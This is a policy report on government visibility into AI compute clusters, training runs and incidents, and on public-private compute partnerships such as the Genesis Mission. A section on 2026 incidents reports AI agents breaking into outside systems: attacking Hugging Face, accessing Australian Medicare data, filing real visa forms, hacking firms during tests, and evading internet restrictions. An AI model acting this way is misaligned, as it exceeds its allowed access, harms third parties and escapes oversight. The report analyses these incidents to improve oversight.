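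The trial should include training runs of different sizes. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulation, the main job accounted for 90% of the power that the AI work could draw, whereas a commercial cluster may run many jobs for different customers at once. The analysts should also estimate the size of each run, because a regulator couldn't determine from a correct label of "training" whether the run had crossed a legal threshold. They should count false alarms for the whole site so that a government can work out how many inspectors it would need.

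If the first group could find the large runs and estimate their size, a government could check developers' reports with equipment it controlled. If only the second group succeeded, the government would need access to the owner's records and trustworthy counters. If both groups failed on reinforcement learning or on the shared run, regulators would have to rely mainly on developers' logs and inspectors with the right to examine them.

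## What governments learn under present rules

A government can learn what a cluster is doing without metering its electricity if the law requires someone to report it. As of late 2026, no AI rule in force in the United States or the European Union requires cluster owners to do this. Officials hear mainly from developers, usually when a model is nearly finished or after an incident. The US government asked for more information in 2024 than it does now.

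### The American attempt, 2023 to 2025

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required the Commerce Department to collect two kinds of report. Developers had to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. Owners had to report clusters with a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ operations per second, along with each cluster's location and computing power. If a developer rented its chips, both the developer and its provider would report, and officials could compare the two accounts.

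The cluster threshold was far above the speed of the early machines. Microsoft's 2020 machine for OpenAI had 10,000 V100s, each with a peak of about 125 teraFLOP/s, for a total of about 1.25×10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Google's TPU v4 pod was slightly slower.

| Machine | Peak 16-bit FLOP/s | Multiple of the cluster threshold | Time for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Azure machine, 2020 | 1.25×10¹⁸ | 0.013 | 6 years |
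| One TPU v4 pod | 1.13×10¹⁸ | 0.011 | 7 years |
| Meta's GenAI 2024a, June 2024 | 2.43×10¹⁹ | 0.24 | 4 months |
| Colossus, September 2024 | 9.9×10¹⁹ | 0.99 | 29 days |
| Colossus, March 2025 | 1.98×10²⁰ | 2 | 15 days |
| Colossus 2, November 2026 | about 1.2×10²¹ | 12 | 2.4 days |

The largest known cluster was about 1% short of the threshold in 16-bit arithmetic when Trump revoked the order in January 2025. But the order didn't specify a number format. An H100 is twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, so a company with 51,000 of them could have been just over the threshold or at about half of it, depending on the format. The reporting requirement also covered clusters that companies were still acquiring, so xAI would probably have had to report its expansion of Colossus. By late 2026, all of the largest American sites would have exceeded the same threshold.

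Commerce did collect some information through a mandatory survey, which it sent on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. Major developers and compute providers had answered by September, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*. The order called for details of current and planned training, who held the trained models' weights and how they protected them, and safety test results. The department treats such answers as confidential, so outsiders can't tell how complete or useful they were.

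In September 2024 Commerce proposed replacing this single survey with quarterly reports (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, Federal Register, 2024). Companies would report any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including those they planned for the next six months. Officials would then send detailed questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. A company that no longer met the thresholds would have to keep filing until it had confirmed seven times that nothing had changed. The reports on future plans were the most valuable part, because many training runs last less than three months and a report on the past quarter could arrive after the model was finished.

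A separate proposal from January 2024 would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report any who were training large models that could help with cyberattacks. It didn't apply to American customers, so officials would not have learned from it how many chips OpenAI was renting from Microsoft.

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, just over three months after the deadline for comments on the quarterly reports. Neither proposal appears to have become a final rule. The power Commerce had used to demand information came from the Defense Production Act, not the order, so a later administration could send out another survey without new legislation.

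### Early access to models

In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which offers the government early access to models. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), officials test a model's ability to carry out cyber operations on classified benchmarks. If the model passes a threshold, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) designates it a "covered frontier model". Its developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

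Participation under the executive order is voluntary, and the order states that it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing. A developer may approach the government while a model is still under development. The order doesn't mention clusters or training compute. According to the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a rejected draft from May would have allowed up to 90 days of access, and some industry officials wanted 14.

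The order left the details to a framework, which officials completed by the 1 August deadline but didn't publish. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It remained secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders didn't know which models it covered. The White House had shown a preview to some companies but mostly left out open-source developers, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026).

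Officials may therefore know more about frontier models than the public does. Developers also have reasons to cooperate with a voluntary scheme. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, suggests that they probably expect resisting to hurt them more than complying, and the government's suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 that summer would have strengthened that expectation. OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 for two weeks before its general release.

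De Mooy argues that the government could publish the trigger for a review and keep its test methods secret. For decades, export rules set the encryption strength or processor speed at which a product needed a licence, so companies could work out their own obligations. A published training-compute threshold would let AI developers do the same, although officials would still need to test capabilities.

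The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria cover too few models, or 30 days is too short to find the risks. It also warns that federal systems holding sensitive details of many companies' models would be an attractive target for spies. A federal register of clusters would carry the same risk.

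The government also tests models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which began as the US AI Safety Institute. Under earlier agreements, Anthropic and OpenAI gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the centre's parent agency, access to major new models before and after release. The agreements didn't cover every frontier developer or provide for publishing the results. According to De Mooy, within days of the June order the administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its assessments. The centre has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

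Tests can reveal a lot about a model's abilities, but they don't show how much compute went into it or whether the developer is training a stronger one. A government that relies on tests learns about each model when the developer is ready to show it.

### The White House accord and task force

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan based on internal controls and independent audits. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

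The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with officials on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that by 31 December each will form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. By the end of January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards in place, and they aim to have an independent board committee meet and review compliance. The controls should keep models from entering other computer systems in unexpected ways. The published schedule sets no date for giving the auditors' findings to the government, and the companies choose and pay the auditors.

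Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days to make recommendations. Its charter reportedly covers whether the law should require laboratories to tell the government about breaches and hacks, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, is designing a system of early warnings and notifications, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. The day after the group's first meeting, NIST, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training.

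The administration has described reporting as an obligation, although no specific law supports this. In October the task force said developers must disclose incidents immediately (Hoefer, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, 2026). Clayton said the group was considering mandatory reporting and told developers, "If your product does that, you are responsible" (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, 2026). He expects the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department to deal with any wrongdoing. Those agencies can investigate a company after an incident, but the company has no clear federal duty to report it to them.

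### State laws

California's SB 53, a 2025 law, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. They must publish how they manage severe risks and report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The largest developers also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally, which gives California some information about models that haven't been released to the public.

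*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that California's law trusts companies to design their own safety practices because they have most of the technical expertise, while public bodies check what the companies claim. The checking is less developed, and the report says that the state still has to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents.

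New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 take effect at the beginning of 2027 and shorten the deadline to 72 hours. They define an incident in essentially the same narrow way as California. For example, a developer's loss of control over a model counts in California only if it causes death or injury. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) concludes that no case of an AI agent breaking out of a test environment has so far clearly met the definition.

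None of these state laws requires Microsoft or Oracle to report a cluster they rent to a developer.

### The EU AI Act

The EU has the broadest binding rules. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP, about half the estimated training compute of GPT-4. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing that threshold, or of learning that it will.

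The second condition matters because modern clusters can reach the threshold so quickly. A cluster of 200,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 35 hours. If the developer then waited two weeks to notify the Commission, the run could pass 10²⁶ FLOP in the meantime. But developers plan runs of this size, so they should know beforehand that a run will cross the threshold. A developer that follows the law should therefore notify the Commission around the time the run begins.

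Developers must also document the compute and energy they used in training and give this information to the Commission's AI Office on request. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

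The Act applies only to models that companies place on the European market, so a developer may not have to notify the Commission of a model it keeps for its own research. It also regulates the developer, not the company that owns the chips. European energy law requires data centres above 500 kW to report their installed IT power and energy use every year, but those figures don't identify the customers or their training runs.

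| Rule | Cluster, training run or model? | When the government learns | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's 2023 order and the 2024 quarterly proposal | All three | Survey in early 2024; quarterly under the proposal, up to six months ahead | Survey yes, until January 2025; quarterly reports never took effect |
| Executive Order 14409 | Model | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | No |
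| CAISI testing agreements | Model | Before and after release | No law requires them |
| White House accord | Model and company controls | No date for reports to government | No |
| California's SB 53 | Model and serious incidents | 15 days after discovering an incident; 24 hours if lives are in danger | Yes |
| New York and Illinois laws | Model and serious incidents | Within 72 hours of an incident | Yes, from 2027 |
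| EU AI Act | Training run, model and serious incidents | Within two weeks of reaching or expecting 10²⁵ FLOP; incidents without undue delay | Yes, for models on the EU market |

### How governments heard about the 2026 incidents

In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) broke into outside systems during tests and training. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, four days before OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers, according to OpenAI's report.

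California officials said the attack didn't meet the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office. Fischer and Presta report that the office found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, although it's unclear whether the law required OpenAI to report at all. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The Commission's guidance adds serious cybersecurity breaches, but it isn't binding.

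In June an OpenAI agent gained access to data from Services Australia, the agency that runs the Medicare health scheme, and to three other systems. OpenAI learned of this in August but did not tell the Australian government until mid-September, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which relays a report in The Guardian. Fischer and Presta add that the notice was an email to a general public inbox. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the privacy consequences minor, and OpenAI apologised for waiting until it had finished its internal investigation.

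The roughly three months between the breach and the email include two delays. A 72-hour rule would have shortened the second, from August to September, if its definition had covered the breach, but not the first, because a developer can't report what it hasn't noticed. To shorten the first delay, either the developer would need better monitoring or the owner of the breached system would need to recognise an AI agent among its ordinary visitors.

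In another example, an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the State Department's real website between May and August. None went any further, and the department said the episode hadn't compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government, and disclosed it publicly in October. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

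These cases support the complaint that governments depend too much on developers' goodwill. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that companies often disclosed breakouts weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. But nobody can tell from the disclosed cases how many incidents remain unknown, or what share the present rules reveal.

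The incidents are much weaker evidence for a duty on cluster owners. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board before and during the attack on Hugging Face. Officials lacked a prompt account of what the agents were doing, which only the developer's logs or the victim's could have provided. The cluster's size, location and owner were not in doubt, and a provider's bill would have shown an ordinary customer using chips it had paid for.

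GovAI recommends better incident rules that would cover near misses as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use, and would specify which records developers must keep. Without a record-keeping requirement, a developer might delete the logs before investigators could examine them.

### Did anyone confirm the training pauses?

Cluster records would be more useful for checking the pauses that developers announced in 2026. In August OpenAI said it had halted for two weeks the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said it had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. In late September OpenAI announced a broader pause covering training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models, after an agent got around restrictions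 on its internet access.

No government agency or outside auditor appears to have publicly confirmed any of these pauses. The companies may well have done what they said, since employees would have noticed a false claim and some might have spoken out. But none of the American rules in the table requires a developer to prove that it has stopped a run. The EU could demand records from a developer whose models it regulates if it opened an investigation.

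Outside observers would have struggled to tell whether OpenAI had stopped its final training runs. If those runs took about 5% of its computing, as its earlier spending suggests, stopping all of them would have freed roughly 95 MW of the 1.9 GW it had at the end of 2025. That power was spread over several sites, and OpenAI could have switched the idle chips to serving users or running other experiments the same day, so satellite images wouldn't have shown the change.

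Commerce's 2024 proposal wouldn't have solved this problem either. A quarterly report could have listed the delayed run among a company's plans, but it wouldn't have shown whether particular chips were idle in the second week of August. Inspectors would need daily usage records from Microsoft, Oracle and OpenAI's other providers to determine that, plus OpenAI's job logs to identify the work that continued. A provider's records alone might show no change, because reinforcement learning consists partly of inference.

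A reporting duty on cluster owners could range from a yearly statement of size to a continuous record of use. A yearly statement is easy to produce and would show a government where large training runs are possible. Only a continuous record would help it check compliance with a pause in training, but that record would expose far more commercial information.

### Since the November elections

Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November 2026. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) reports that they won 256 seats in the House and 55 in the Senate, and predicts hearings, document requests and subpoenas on government AI policy and companies' safety practices, starting in January. A committee could ask a cloud company for billing records or a developer for training logs without a new law. But its inquiry would cover only the companies and dates it chose, and might end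 when its members turned to another subject.

A permanent reporting duty would be harder to pass. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome opposition, and Congress needs two-thirds of each house to override a president's veto. Democrats alone have neither majority. Draft legislation in Congress would require audits and security tests of frontier models, and De Mooy notes that it uses the old threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. A 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats is due to expire in December, which could make businesses more reluctant to report attacks by AI agents.

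California may act first. On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations from an expert panel, and legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026), the panel would widen the range of incidents that companies must report and cut the deadline for critical ones from 15 days to 48 hours. Developers would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. No rule now in force requires such a figure, which would show how a developer divides its computing power, not only how much it has.

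The recommendations also call for independent tests during training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The state might assign auditors to companies instead of letting each company hire its own. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories to get more work. If he is right, the auditors that companies hire under the White House accord will face the same pressure.

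California has an unusual advantage because several leading developers have their headquarters there. But the panel's proposals concern developers, and many of the machines they use are in Tennessee, Texas and Indiana. To check a developer's compute figure, California would have to obtain records from out-of-state owners or persuade the developer to authorise their release.

### Governments without large clusters

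Most governments have no frontier-scale cluster to inspect, but they can still set conditions for companies that sell AI models to their citizens, as the EU does. The EU has far less computing capacity than the United States, yet American developers must notify it of large models they place on its market. A company may hand over records about a cluster in the United States to avoid losing access to that market or being fined a share of its worldwide turnover.

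Australia is considering similar duties on a smaller scale. After the Medicare case, its government accepted all 18 recommendations of an urgent review, and Albanese promised a new AI safety regulator. The government will consider requiring prompt notice of incidents, independent model assessments and published safety frameworks. It will also consider making it a crime for developers to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. A developer would find it hard to object to telling a country about a break-in there, but a country with a small market has less power to demand details of training done elsewhere.

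Such a government can make the developer answer questions but can't easily verify the answers. It has no electricity meter to read or site to visit, so it depends on the provider or the government of the country where the chips are. Help from the US government is uncertain. Conner lists among the open questions about the secret American framework whether it prevents developers from sharing their models with foreign governments.

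Conversely, a country may know about a cluster but not about the models trained on it. Malaysia hosts DayOne's large site at Nusajaya and could require the owner to report its chips, power use and customers. But if a customer trained a model there and sold it only in other countries, Malaysia might learn nothing about the model.

### Comparing company reports with an audit

An audit of one past quarter could show whether governments are missing much. Each leading developer would list its training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, with the dates, sites and chip-hours. An independent team would check the lists against billing records from cloud providers and electricity readings from the sites, and could examine job logs wherever the totals didn't match. For Google and other companies that own their chips, the team would have to start from chip inventories and internal scheduling records.

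The team would then compare its list with what each government had already learned, and when, from model tests, notifications and private briefings. This comparison needs officials' cooperation, because the American framework is secret and the government may know things it hasn't published. The quarter should include August 2026 so the auditors could also check the announced pauses.

Commerce should still have developers' answers to its 2024 survey. As a first comparison, it could check them against providers' records from the same months, without asking developers for new reports. Large omissions would suggest that even a compulsory developer report needs independent evidence from the owner. Close agreement would be encouraging, though companies might be less careful in a voluntary scheme than in a survey they had to answer by law.

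To check incident reporting, the auditors would take a random sample of agents' logs, look for unauthorised access to outside systems, and count how many cases the developer had found and reported. If developers had reported nearly all of these incidents and officials knew of the large training runs in time to act, a duty on cluster owners would add little. If the auditors found unreported runs, governments would have a strong reason to collect records from cluster owners. If they found mostly unreported incidents, wider incident rules and regular access to developers' logs would help more than a register of clusters.

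## How much computing power partnerships have delivered

Under present rules, governments learn little about what happens on private clusters, but they can use some of a company's chips without knowing what it is training. American agencies and researchers have obtained computing time, software and finished models through agreements. It is less clear whether such agreements can supply enough computing power for a frontier training run.

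The largest training run known in 2025 took about 4×10²⁶ FLOP. At 40% utilisation, that is about 280 million H100-hours, or 130,000 H100s running together for 90 days, and it would cost about $560 million at an illustrative $2 an hour. Matching GPT-4's estimated training compute would take far less, at 14 million H100-hours and $28 million. Either run would need its chips on one network and free at the same time, so a large total of donated hours may still not be enough.

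### Company contributions to the National AI Research Resource

The National AI Research Resource pilot has the longest record of any American partnership of this kind. When the National Science Foundation launched it in January 2024, Nvidia promised $30 million in support, including $24 million of time on its cloud service, and Microsoft promised $20 million in Azure credits. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on subjects such as AI safety, and Anthropic offered ten climate researchers access to its models. Public supercomputers provided much of the remaining capacity.

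At $2 an hour, the computing time from Nvidia and Microsoft would be 22 million H100-hours, about one and a half times the estimated amount used to train GPT-4. But the pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators over two and a half years. Split equally, the time would have given each of them 34 H100s for a month, enough for about a ninth of GPT-3's training. This estimate is rough because the companies set their own prices and many projects ran on public machines.

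For most academics that is still a large improvement, since a typical AI researcher in the 2024 survey could use about four GPUs at a time. The pilot achieved its purpose of giving many people some computing power. It gave the government no part in the companies' own training, and no project had enough computing power to train a model comparable to theirs.

### The Genesis Mission's partners and projects

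The Genesis Mission is more ambitious. The executive order that created it (Federal Register, 2025) calls for using federal scientific data to train "scientific foundation models", which are large models that researchers can adapt to many tasks in a field. However, a model of proteins or materials may need far less computing power to train than a general chatbot.

The early agreements did not secure a fixed number of chips. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* lists xAI among the 24 organisations with agreements. In *The Genesis Mission*, Jamison (2026) describes Oracle's agreement as non-binding and Nvidia's as a memorandum of understanding, which usually records intentions without creating enforceable duties. Anthropic agreed to provide AI tools and technical expertise.

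In February 2026 the department set up a consortium to turn these intentions into projects. According to ExecutiveGov, the consortium helps members find partners and sign agreements, publicises funding and tracks results. A company called TechWerx administers it. In July the consortium had 41 companies, non-profits and philanthropies as members, alongside the national laboratories, and by November about 70 organisations were participating.

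The first 278 research awards followed in July. Universities led 168, national laboratories 87 and companies 19, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). The winners get access to AI models and software from industry partners, and to supercomputers at the laboratories and "partner facilities". The department did not announce how many chips the partner facilities would set aside.

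The funding opportunity behind these awards totalled $293 million, or about $1 million per award. In October the Department of Energy added 12 larger awards worth $159 million in total, about $13 million each. According to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), one recipient, Commonwealth Fusion Systems, will build a detailed simulation of its experimental fusion machine. Another, a team at the University of California San Diego, will enlarge a database of RNA structures fivefold and use it to train models. A $13 million award would not cover the estimated cost of GPT-4's training run even if the team spent it all on chips, so a team that wanted to train at that scale would need a partner's donation.

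Most of the results officials have reported so far concern the programme's size. Gil, the mission's director, told a conference in November that it had received more than 5,000 proposals and started 297 projects, according to MeriTalk. Laboratory teams have also prepared hundreds of datasets for use with AI. One year is too short to judge whether the mission will reach its goal of doubling the productivity of American research within a decade. It is long enough to count the computing time that partners have supplied, but officials have reported that contribution in dollars.

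### What $2.4 billion in pledges could buy

On 8 October 2026 the White House announced that 11 companies had promised the Genesis Mission $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing resources. MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission* lists $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD, $200 million from OpenAI, and $150 million each from Anthropic and Google. AMP and Emerald AI pledged $100 million each, and Armada, Crusoe, Micron and Amazon's cloud division pledged $50 million each. Mother Jones' *Trump calls on AI to speed up science* (2026) also names xAI and Palantir as contributors, but neither is on MeriTalk's list, where the pledges add up to the full $2.4 billion.

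If the whole pledge were computing time at $2 per H100-hour, it would come to 1.2 billion hours. That is enough for four training runs as large as the biggest known in 2025, but it equals only about six weeks of the full capacity of Colossus 2, one leading company's machine.

The computing is certainly worth less than the full pledge, which also includes software and access to finished models. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) describes the contributions as a mix of tools and credits. By November the total had reached $2.5 billion in "compute, model access, tokens and more", according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Developers charge for the use of their models by the token, so donated tokens let scientists query an existing model but don't provide chips to train a new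 one.

It is also unclear how much of the October pledge was new, though it was probably no more than about $1.7 billion. In July the Department of Energy (2026) had announced more than $800 million in partner commitments, which included scientific expertise and direct funding as well as computing. Adding the October pledge to that would give at least $3.2 billion, but officials were still giving a total of $2.5 billion in November. The October figure therefore probably included at least $700 million of the July commitments.

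Amazon has given the most detail about its terms. It will provide up to $50 million in cloud credits over three years, and teams from federal science agencies and their research partners must submit proposals to get them. At $2 an hour per chip, the full amount would rent about 950 H100s for the three years. The programme divides the credits among selected projects, but a single team that received them all at once could complete a training run of GPT-4's estimated size.

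**Comparison with company spending.** Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a Financial Times count made after their first-quarter results. The $2.4 billion pledge is about 0.3% of that. The two sums measure different things, so the comparison only gives a sense of scale.

Capital spending is money companies pay out, while donors set the value of their own credits, which can cost them much less to provide. An H100 and its share of the server use about 12 cents of electricity an hour. A company can donate an hour valued at $2 for little more than 12 cents if the chip would otherwise have been idle, but it gives up the full $2 if a paying customer was waiting. The donated hour is worth the same to the public either way, but its stated value is a poor measure of what the donor gave up.

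Only Amazon and Google are among both the 11 donors and the four big spenders. Together they pledged $200 million, or 0.03% of the $725 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic rent their chips, so it is more informative to compare their pledges with their cloud bills. OpenAI's pledge equals 1.2% of its reported bill for 2025, and Anthropic's equals 2.2%. If the pledges run for several years, the yearly shares are smaller.

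### Machines at Oak Ridge, Argonne and Los Alamos

What the government gets from Lux, the machine at Oak Ridge that AMD helped finance, is easier to measure. The Genesis Mission's half of the machine is equivalent to about 35 million H100-hours a year, worth $70 million at $2 an hour. In one year it should supply more computing time than Amazon's credits would buy in three. Lux opened only in November 2026, so these figures describe its capacity rather than how much it has been used so far.

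Nvidia and Oracle plan to build Solstice, a 100,000-GPU machine, with Argonne. If its GPUs match Nvidia's GB200, Solstice could perform 4×10²⁶ FLOP, the scale of a recent frontier run, in about 47 days, or in about three months on half the chips. No other agreement with the Energy Department provides for so many chips on one network.

At Los Alamos, the government obtained a company's models instead of its chips. In January 2025, OpenAI announced plans to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer the laboratory already owned. Scientists at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three laboratories responsible for nuclear weapons research, would share it. Los Alamos moved Venado to a classified network later that year, so researchers can use the model with data they couldn't send to OpenAI's servers.

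Venado has 2,560 Nvidia GH200 chips, each roughly as fast as an H100 in training. GPT-4's estimated training run would take more than seven months on it, assuming nobody else used it, but it has ample memory to run a finished model for many scientists. A laboratory that holds a model's files may also be able to count its parameters. To estimate the training compute, it would also need to know how many tokens OpenAI used, which the files don't show. The arrangement therefore gives the government secure use of a frontier developer's model but very little information about how the company made it.

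### Defence contracts

The Pentagon has the budget to buy the cloud computing it needs. Its Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability contract, signed in December 2022 with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, allows up to $9 billion in orders. Military offices use it for ordinary storage and software as well as AI chips. If the full $9 billion went to H100 time at $2 per chip-hour, it would buy enough for 16 training runs of 4×10²⁶ FLOP. The contract makes capacity easier to order but doesn't reserve any particular cluster.

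In mid-2025 the Pentagon also signed AI contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, covering prototypes and the use of the companies' models. In December 2025 the department launched GenAI.mil, which offered its staff a government version of Google's Gemini. The department obtained working AI systems for a very large number of people, but the developers had already decided how to train the models.

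Access to a finished model can also end quickly, as it did when the Pentagon excluded Anthropic. The company still pledged $150 million to the Genesis Mission in October 2026. The Pentagon is part of the mission, and it is unclear from the announcements whether teams it funds can use Anthropic's contribution.

The Pentagon expects its own Genesis spending to grow from over $200 million in the 2026 fiscal year to more than $1.3 billion in 2027, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026). Part of this will pay for a high-performance computing system for biosecurity, developed with Lawrence Livermore. The Pentagon plans to spend $30 million on the system in 2026 and $150 million in 2027, according to Skinner, who writes for SSTI, an innovation policy non-profit. The $150 million could buy about 4,300 H100s at the price xAI paid per chip for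 Colossus.

Amazon plans to build far more capacity for government customers, investing up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing infrastructure, according to PYMNTS, a business news site. Amazon put the planned addition at nearly 1.3 gigawatts, more than any single site in Epoch AI's November 2026 ranking. The plan shows that a company will build at the largest scale for public customers if it expects them to pay. But Amazon would divide the capacity among regions for unclassified, secret and top-secret work, so it wouldn't form one training cluster, and agencies would still have to pay to use it.

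### Agreements in Britain, Japan and India

Britain signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI in July 2025. The two sides agreed to explore investment in British data centres and the use of AI in public services, and to share more technical information with the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. The memorandum is voluntary and does not promise any amount of computing power. The shared information may give Britain some insight into how OpenAI's models develop, which is more than a grant of cloud credits provides, but officials have no right to see or alter a training run.

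The United States and Japan announced a $1 billion partnership in 2026 as part of the Genesis Mission. FedScoop's *US, Japan enter $1B strategic partnership to fuel Genesis Mission efforts* reports that each country is investing $500,000, presumably a mistake for $500 million. Gil said the sum reflects computing, data, facilities and expertise. Like companies, governments describe existing resources as investment, and this figure is as hard to convert into chip-hours as the companies' pledges are.

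India has used agreements with cloud companies more directly for training. Its government subsidises the rental of privately owned GPUs, and in April 2025 it chose the start-up Sarvam to build a national language model. Officials allotted the company 4,096 H100s for six months. At 40% utilisation those chips could perform about 2.6×10²⁵ FLOP in that time, slightly more than the estimate for GPT-4 but less than a tenth of the largest run known in 2025. The allotment shows that a government can arrange a substantial training run on hardware it does not own. India did so by giving the chips to one developer, whereas the American pilot divided its resources among hundreds of teams.

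### Who controlled the training runs

There appears to be no public record of a government training a large model on a frontier company's main cluster. The Indian government chose Sarvam as a developer but left the training to the company, which uses chips that cloud companies rent out. The closest American case is a project at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation and Nvidia announced $152 million for the institute to build open models for scientists, including $77 million from Nvidia. If Nvidia's share were all computing time at $2 per chip-hour, it would allow about 5.5×10²⁵ FLOP of training. The institute decides how to train the models, and the government influences the work as a funder.

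The table separates three kinds of access: having a say in a company's frontier training run, being able to observe one, and using machines or finished models.

| Arrangement | What partners promised | Position in late 2026 | Government's access |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Research Resource pilot | $50 million from Nvidia and Microsoft at launch | About 900 teams and educators supported, partly on public machines | Use |
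| Genesis company pledges | $2.5 billion in computing, models and other help | 297 projects; no published total of hours | Use |
| Lux | Half of 3.5 million node-hours a year | Open since November | Use, with control of its own half |
| Solstice | 100,000 GPUs | Planned | Depends on the partners' shares |
| OpenAI models at Los Alamos | Finished models on a government machine | In classified use since 2025 | Use |
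| Pentagon AI contracts | Up to $200 million with each of four developers | In use, except Anthropic's | Use |
| Britain's agreement with OpenAI | Technical information, no fixed capacity | Voluntary cooperation | Limited view |
| Indian support for Sarvam | 4,096 H100s for six months | Allotted in 2025 | Choice of developer |

A secret agreement could exist, especially for intelligence or weapons work. One that supplied enough computing power to match the largest known training runs would be hard to hide completely, because a company that gave up 130,000 H100s for three months would have to delay its own training or turn away customers. A smaller classified run could easily escape notice.

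The lack of a public case doesn't prove that companies would refuse to give a government a whole cluster. Agencies have mostly asked for help with particular scientific problems or for finished models, and getting a finished model costs far less than training a comparable one. Few agencies have a team that could manage a frontier training run. The record is good evidence that agreements can supply useful research capacity, but it is only weak evidence of what would happen if a government asked for a whole cluster.

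### Dependence on suppliers and cuts to other research

Critics object to the terms of this help. Soon after the Genesis order, PYMNTS argued that the order's list of collaborators made the largest cloud and chip companies "gatekeepers of federally-backed scientific compute". Nvidia and AMD account for more than 60% of the October pledge. Amazon applies its credits to existing contracts, so a team can't take them to a cheaper provider. A team that has built its software and stored its data on Amazon's machines may also find it expensive to leave when the credits run out.

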